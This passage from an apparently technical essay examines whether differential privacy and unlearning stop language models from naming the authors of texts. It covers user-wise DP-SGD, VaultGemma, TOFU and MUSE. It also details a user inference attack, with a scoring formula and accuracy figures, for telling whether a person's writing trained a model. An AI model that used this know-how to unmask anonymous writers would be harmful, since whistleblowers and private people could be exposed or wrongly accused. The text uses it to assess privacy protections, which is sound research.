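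The results from HaRT support this objection. Using a person's earlier messages nearly halved perplexity, but the gains on practical tasks were small. HaRT's F1 score was 78.3 for sentiment, compared with 76.8 for GPT-2, and 71.1 for detecting someone's stance on an issue, compared with 68.6. When Soni and colleagues gave HaRT no earlier messages for these tasks, its scores fell by less than a point, to 77.7 and 70.8.

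Sentiment and stance are narrow tasks, however, and an assistant may need to adapt to a writer in ways that these tasks don't measure. Someone who asks for help with the last chapter of a novel wants it to sound like the earlier chapters. A developer could measure the effect by testing the model on such requests before and after removing authorship information, instead of relying on log-loss.

Removing a model's ability to name authors may harm prediction much less. The mixture of authors doesn't need names, so a model that has forgotten whose style is whose can predict an unsigned text as well as before. It can no longer use a byline to predict the style of a signed text, but that loss has the same limit of 19.9 bits per text for a million equally likely authors. Removing the ability completely would harm prediction more, because some of it depends on useful facts. In the test by Desai and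 colleagues, Opus 5.5 could suggest an author of about half the papers from the title and abstract alone, so a developer would also have to remove knowledge of who studies what.

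## What can differential privacy and unlearning remove?

A model's ability to name an author depends on what it learned in training. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn about any one person during training, while unlearning is meant to remove what a finished model has learned.

### One record or one person

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing a piece of data can change the probability of any training outcome. Training involves chance, such as in the order of the texts, so the same data can produce many different models.

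Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the formal definition. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that are the same except for the data in question. A training method $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

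A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The $\delta$ is an allowance for exceptions, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

$D$ and $D'$ differ by one record, such as an email, under example-level privacy, and by everything one person contributed under user-level privacy. Ganesh and Charles (2025) point out in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that most work protects single examples. This leaves prolific writers with the least protection. In Chua and colleagues' collection of emails from the company Enron, half the senders have at most two records, but one has 5,049.

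An example-level guarantee also gives a whole person some protection, but this weakens quickly as the number of records they contributed grows. For someone who contributed $k$ records, the simplest calculation replaces $\varepsilon$ with $k\varepsilon$ and also increases $\delta$. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns that example-level privacy may fail when a person's records share features, and writing style is one such feature.

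The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model, as long as they don't go back to the training data. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property post-processing invariance. It means that neither clever prompting nor reading every token probability can get around the bound.

### How often could the model name someone?

Suppose a model trained without a woman's writing would name her as the author of an anonymous post with probability 0.1%. With user-level differential privacy at $\varepsilon=2$, training on her writing can raise this to at most $e^2\times0.1\%$, or about 0.74%, plus $\delta$.

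At $\varepsilon=8$, the same calculation gives 298%, which is no limit. Applying the definition to the opposite outcome, that the model doesn't name her, gives a slightly better bound of 99.97%. The table uses whichever bound is lower and ignores $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest chance of naming, if 0.1% without her data | Highest chance of naming, if 20% without her data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 33% |
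| 1 | 0.27% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 89% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 96% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The last column could describe someone others have written about. Differential privacy limits how much her own data can change the result, but a model may be able to name her without it.

These figures are upper limits, so a real model may reveal much less. A developer who trains at $\varepsilon=8$ may well have protected people in practice, but the mathematical guarantee is too weak at that value to ensure it.

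The definition also limits how much evidence a model can provide about who was in its training data. If we ignore $\delta$, someone who starts at even odds on whether the woman's writing was used can become at most 88% certain at $\varepsilon=2$.

### Training with a limit on each person

Language models learn by adjusting their weights in small steps. At each step, the program computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to predict some text better. User-level training limits each person's influence on the step and then hides it with noise. Chua and colleagues describe a version called user-wise DP-SGD:

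1. Group the training texts by person.
2. Pick a random batch of people, and some text by each of them.
3. Average the gradients from each person's text, which gives one gradient per person.
4. Clip each person's gradient, meaning that if its overall size is above a fixed limit, scale it down to the limit.
5. Average the clipped gradients over the batch, add random noise, and update the weights.

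If the limit is 1 and the batch has 1,000 people, nobody can move the average by more than 0.001, whether they wrote two emails or 5,049. The noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size. Larger batches need less noise because each person's share of the average is smaller.

The alternative is to keep at most $k$ records per person, train with example-level privacy, and add enough noise to protect a group of $k$ records. This needs fewer changes to existing software. On the emails and a collection of book summaries, user-wise training gave slightly lower perplexity in seven of eight comparisons.

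In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) studied the same two approaches and found that sampling and clipping by person was significantly better when the privacy requirement was strict or the computing budget was large. The largest models they trained had several hundred million parameters, and their largest datasets covered several hundred thousand people, still far below the scale at which a leading chatbot is trained.

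Grouping the texts by user is also a practical obstacle. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that the whole training pipeline has to keep track of each text's user, and that the well-known software libraries for private training didn't yet offer the method. For text from the open web, the developer often doesn't know who wrote what. Someone who keeps a signed blog and an anonymous one would count as two people. If each blog is protected at $\varepsilon=2$, the two together are protected only at $\varepsilon=4$, and the limit in the earlier example rises from 0.74% to about 5.5%.

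### Detecting whose writing a model learned from

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, show that without this protection, an attacker can determine whether a company used a particular person's writing to fine-tune a model. The attacker needs some of the person's writing, but not the texts the company used.

For each of the attacker's $m$ texts, the attack compares the probability under the fine-tuned model, $P_{\text{tuned}}$, with the probability under a reference model that wasn't fine-tuned on that person's data, $P_{\text{ref}}$:

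$$\hat T=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}$$

A high score suggests that the person's writing was in the fine-tuning data. The reference model is necessary because any model can easily predict a text full of common phrases. This method uses likelihood attribution to answer a different question. The attacker knows who wrote the texts and wants to know whether the model has learned from that author.

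Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, on three collections of text. The attack's AUC for telling contributors from non-contributors was 88% for Enron emails, 66% for news sites and 56% for Reddit users, compared with 50% for guessing. The Enron collection had only 136 senders, compared with 5,194 users in the Reddit collection, so each sender contributed a large share of the data. Emails also contain names and signatures.

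They also derived limits on the average score, in nats, for models that fit their data perfectly. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the fine-tuning data that comes from person *a*, and let $P_{-a}$ be the mixture of everyone else's writing:

$$\ln\alpha+D(P_a\|P_{-a})\;<\;\bar T\;\le\;\alpha\,\chi^2(P_a\|P_{-a})$$

The $\chi^2$ term, like the KL divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. People are therefore most exposed if they contribute a lot of the data or write unlike everybody else, and are hard to detect otherwise.

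A small habit can make someone stand out. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same 10-token string into every comment by a Reddit user, the AUC rose from 56% to 65%. An email signature or a favourite phrase might have the same effect.

A larger model didn't make the attack more accurate. The model with 1.3 billion parameters predicted news articles better than the one with 125 million, by about 0.4 nats per token, but the improvement was about equal on the sites it was trained on and the sites it wasn't. The attack's AUC was 65.3%, compared with 65.8% for the smaller model.

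### Which defences worked

Clipping the gradient of each example or batch, without adding noise, had no effect on the attack. Stopping training early didn't help much either. On news, the attack reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the fine-tuning, long before the model stopped improving.

Removing exact duplicates lowered the AUC on news from 65.7% to 59.1%. Limiting how much each source contributed worked better. When news sources with an inserted string contributed five articles each instead of 100, the AUC fell from 77% to almost chance. But a company that discards most of what each user wrote needs a great many users to have enough text left.

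Example-level differential privacy gave partial protection on the Enron emails:

| | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=32$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the attack | 64.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 88.1% |
| Log-loss on new emails (nats per token) | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.43 |

Even training with $\varepsilon=32$, which guarantees practically no privacy, removed most of the attack's advantage. This may be partly because the private models learned less from the emails overall. With ordinary training, the loss fell below 2.67 after a third of one pass through the data.

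The average also doesn't show the risk to the most exposed people. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-contributors, the attack correctly flagged three of 68 contributors (4.4%) without differential privacy and six (8.8%) at $\varepsilon=2$. The increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that example-level privacy protected this group.

### What user-level training costs

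Chua and colleagues measured the cost by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 with user-wise training. The table shows perplexity on text held out from training.

| | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, protected by sender | 35.08 | 33.36 | 30.98 | 28.32 | 18.64 |
| Book summaries, protected by book | 27.43 | 27.29 | 27.15 | 27.02 | 24.12 |

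The private models lost 0.6 to 0.9 bits per token on the emails. That is more than ten times the 0.05-bit gap assumed earlier between two similar authors, so most of the loss probably has little to do with authorship. The noise makes everything harder to learn, including facts and phrases that many Enron employees shared.

The penalty looks smaller for the book summaries, at about 0.17 bits. But there were only about 184 books, and perplexity hardly changed between $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=8$. The private models may have learned little from the summaries at any of these settings. If so, the penalty is small because there was little to learn.

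These drawbacks should shrink as the data includes more people, because each person needs a smaller share of the influence on the model. The experiments don't show how large the drawbacks would be if a developer applied user-level privacy to all of a large model's training.

### VaultGemma

Google has trained a language model with differential privacy from the start, but the guarantee covers a different unit. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as the largest Gemma 2 model. It was the largest open-weight model with such a guarantee when Google released it. The guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

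The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than each person, and someone with 4,096 tokens of writing, perhaps 3,000 words, could fill four sequences. By the simple group calculation, their protection would be $\varepsilon=8$, where the bound on naming is close to useless. Tighter calculations exist for this kind of training, so the true figure may be lower. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate.

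The report did find a practical benefit. When given 50-token openings from about a million training samples, the model never continued with the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas every earlier non-private Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount. This test would not show whether the model had learned a person's style, because a model can predict someone's writing habits well without being able to reproduce their text.

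VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Its largest gap with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, was in trivia recall (11.2% versus 39.8%). Gemma 3 is also newer in other ways, so differential privacy may not account for the whole difference. Still, a model that recalls fewer facts will presumably name fewer authors, since naming depends heavily on familiarity with the person.

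Lower recall creates other risks if the model still answers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is about the relationship between private training and false statements. False statements also matter when a model guesses who wrote an anonymous text, because a wrong guess means somebody else is accused of writing it.

### Forgetting fictitious authors

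Unlearning aims to make an already trained model behave as if it had never been trained on the chosen data. Retraining without that data would achieve this, but it is too expensive to repeat for every removal request.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created *TOFU*, a test that compares unlearning with retraining. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, covering details such as birthplace, genre and awards. They fine-tuned a model on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model on only the remaining authors.

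They tried four objectives:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training and raises the log-loss on the answers to be forgotten.
- **Gradient difference** does the same while lowering the log-loss on the answers to be kept.
- **KL minimisation** raises the log-loss on the forgotten answers while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they were.
- **Preference optimisation** trains the model to reply "I don't know", or something similar, to questions about the forgotten authors.

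To check whether a model still retains a fact, Maini and colleagues divide the probability it gives to false answers by the probability it gives to a true one. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. If the model gives an average probability per token of 0.5 to a reworded true answer and 0.1 to false ones such as "romance", the ratio is 0.2. A model that was never trained on text about her should give a ratio closer to 1.

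They compute this ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, under both the unlearned model and the comparison model. They then test whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is the "forget quality", so a high value is good. They measure "model utility" separately, by testing how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world.

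None of the four methods worked well. When the models had to forget two authors, the p-value never reached 0.05, a clear failure because a test based on only 40 questions should be fairly easy to pass. When they had to forget more authors, some models reached a high forget quality but became unusable, and some produced gibberish after two passes through the data, such as an answer about an author's literary plans that ended in "running running running".

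In one experiment, unlearning did the most damage to related knowledge. Scores fell sharply on the invented authors the model was meant to remember, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

Later methods did better. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a form of gradient ascent whose updates shrink once the unwanted text has become improbable. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) also replaced gradient ascent and kept most of the model's utility. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, out of a maximum of 1.

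### Passages, and facts that remain

TOFU tests the unlearning of facts about authors. *MUSE* (2024) tests the unlearning of news articles and books, with questions whose answers are short phrases copied from the text. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists MUSE's six criteria. The model should no longer complete passages word for word, answer questions about them, or reveal that they were in its training data. It should keep its other abilities, and the method should handle large deletions and repeated requests.

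A model can pass such tests and still hold the information. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives an example about the genre of an invented writer, Kalkidan Abera. After unlearning with questions in Hindi spelled in Roman letters, the model gave the correct answer to that kind of question a likelihood below 0.001, down from 0.538. For the same question in Hindi script, the likelihood fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

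*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) similarly found that unlearning done in one language was mostly confined to that language. Testing in one language and one phrasing is not enough to confirm that someone's name has been removed from a model.

### Does unlearning remove an author's style?

Neither TOFU nor MUSE shows whether unlearning removes a model's ability to recognize an author's style. TOFU's authors are invented and have no writing of their own, and GPT-4 wrote all the text about them. A model could forget where a real novelist was born and still predict her sentences unusually well.

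Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, come closest to testing style. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 500 passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, in modern Dutch or English translation. They then used negative preference optimisation to make it forget about 130 of the passages. Another LLM compared the model's output with the original passages and scored how similar they were in writing style and narrative voice, from 0 to 1.

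The scores fell from nearly 1 to between 0.25 and 0.35. Before fine-tuning, the average for style and voice had been 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch, so Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that some of the authors' style remained.

Two problems weaken that conclusion. The fine-tuned model was reproducing the passages almost word for word, so its style was bound to match, and much of the drop in similarity may only show that it stopped copying. The prompts also differed. The original model was asked for general scenes, while the later versions got questions from the training set, which mention particular characters and ask for a particular style, so some of the remaining similarity could come from the prompts.

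The experiment also didn't measure log-probabilities. No one seems to have published a test of whether unlearning a person's writing removes the signal that likelihood attribution uses. A researcher could use Kandpal and colleagues' attack to test this by unlearning some of a blogger's posts, then comparing how well that model and a model retrained without those posts predict the blogger's other posts.

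The two models should predict the new posts equally well. If the unlearned model still predicts them better, it has kept something about the blogger. If it predicts them much worse, an investigator who notices the unusually poor predictions can guess whose writing the developer tried to remove.

### Learned and supplied information

Differential privacy limits what a model learns about a person in training, and unlearning tries to remove it afterward. In-context conditioning doesn't need the model to have learned anything about the person, because the investigator supplies the writing sample in the prompt.

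Differentially private training is unlikely to stop a model from using a writing sample to attribute text. It limits what the model learns from any one person, but the model can still learn patterns that many people share. One such pattern is that a text tends to continue in the style in which it began, and a model needs little more than that to use a writing sample. A privately trained model may attribute text less accurately because it predicts less well in general, but better training methods should reduce this side effect.

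Unlearning can impair a model's ability to use information supplied in the prompt, at least for facts. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) put the forgotten information back into the prompt and found that unlearned models often couldn't use it. Some answered with repeated fragments of words. The paper treats this as a fault to fix, since a user who pastes in a biography expects the model to use it. Leaving it unfixed would protect only people whose data the developer had chosen to remove, and an investigator could switch to another model.

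### Text by other people

Both methods also require someone to decide which text belongs to a person. If ten people quote a blogger's post in their own comments, those copies count as other people's data under user-level privacy. Protecting the blogger's words would mean protecting all eleven contributors as a group. Multiplying $\varepsilon=2$ per person by eleven gives a group bound of $\varepsilon=22$, which is too weak to offer meaningful protection. Email threads have the same problem, because a reply often includes the message it answers.

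A model can also learn what a reviewer works on from text other people wrote, such as the reviewer's university page, a news profile or the acknowledgements in a colleague's thesis. Removing only the reviewer's own papers would not remove what the model learned from these sources, but removing everything that mentions the reviewer would also take out work by other people, who may want the model trained on it.

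Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the data to forget is a major challenge in itself, which TOFU avoids by supplying the list. They expect most requests to come from private individuals who appear only a few times in the training data, for whom unlearning is more realistic than for celebrities. Anonymous writing is harder still, because to delete a whistleblower's posts on request, the developer would first have to learn which posts the whistleblower wrote.
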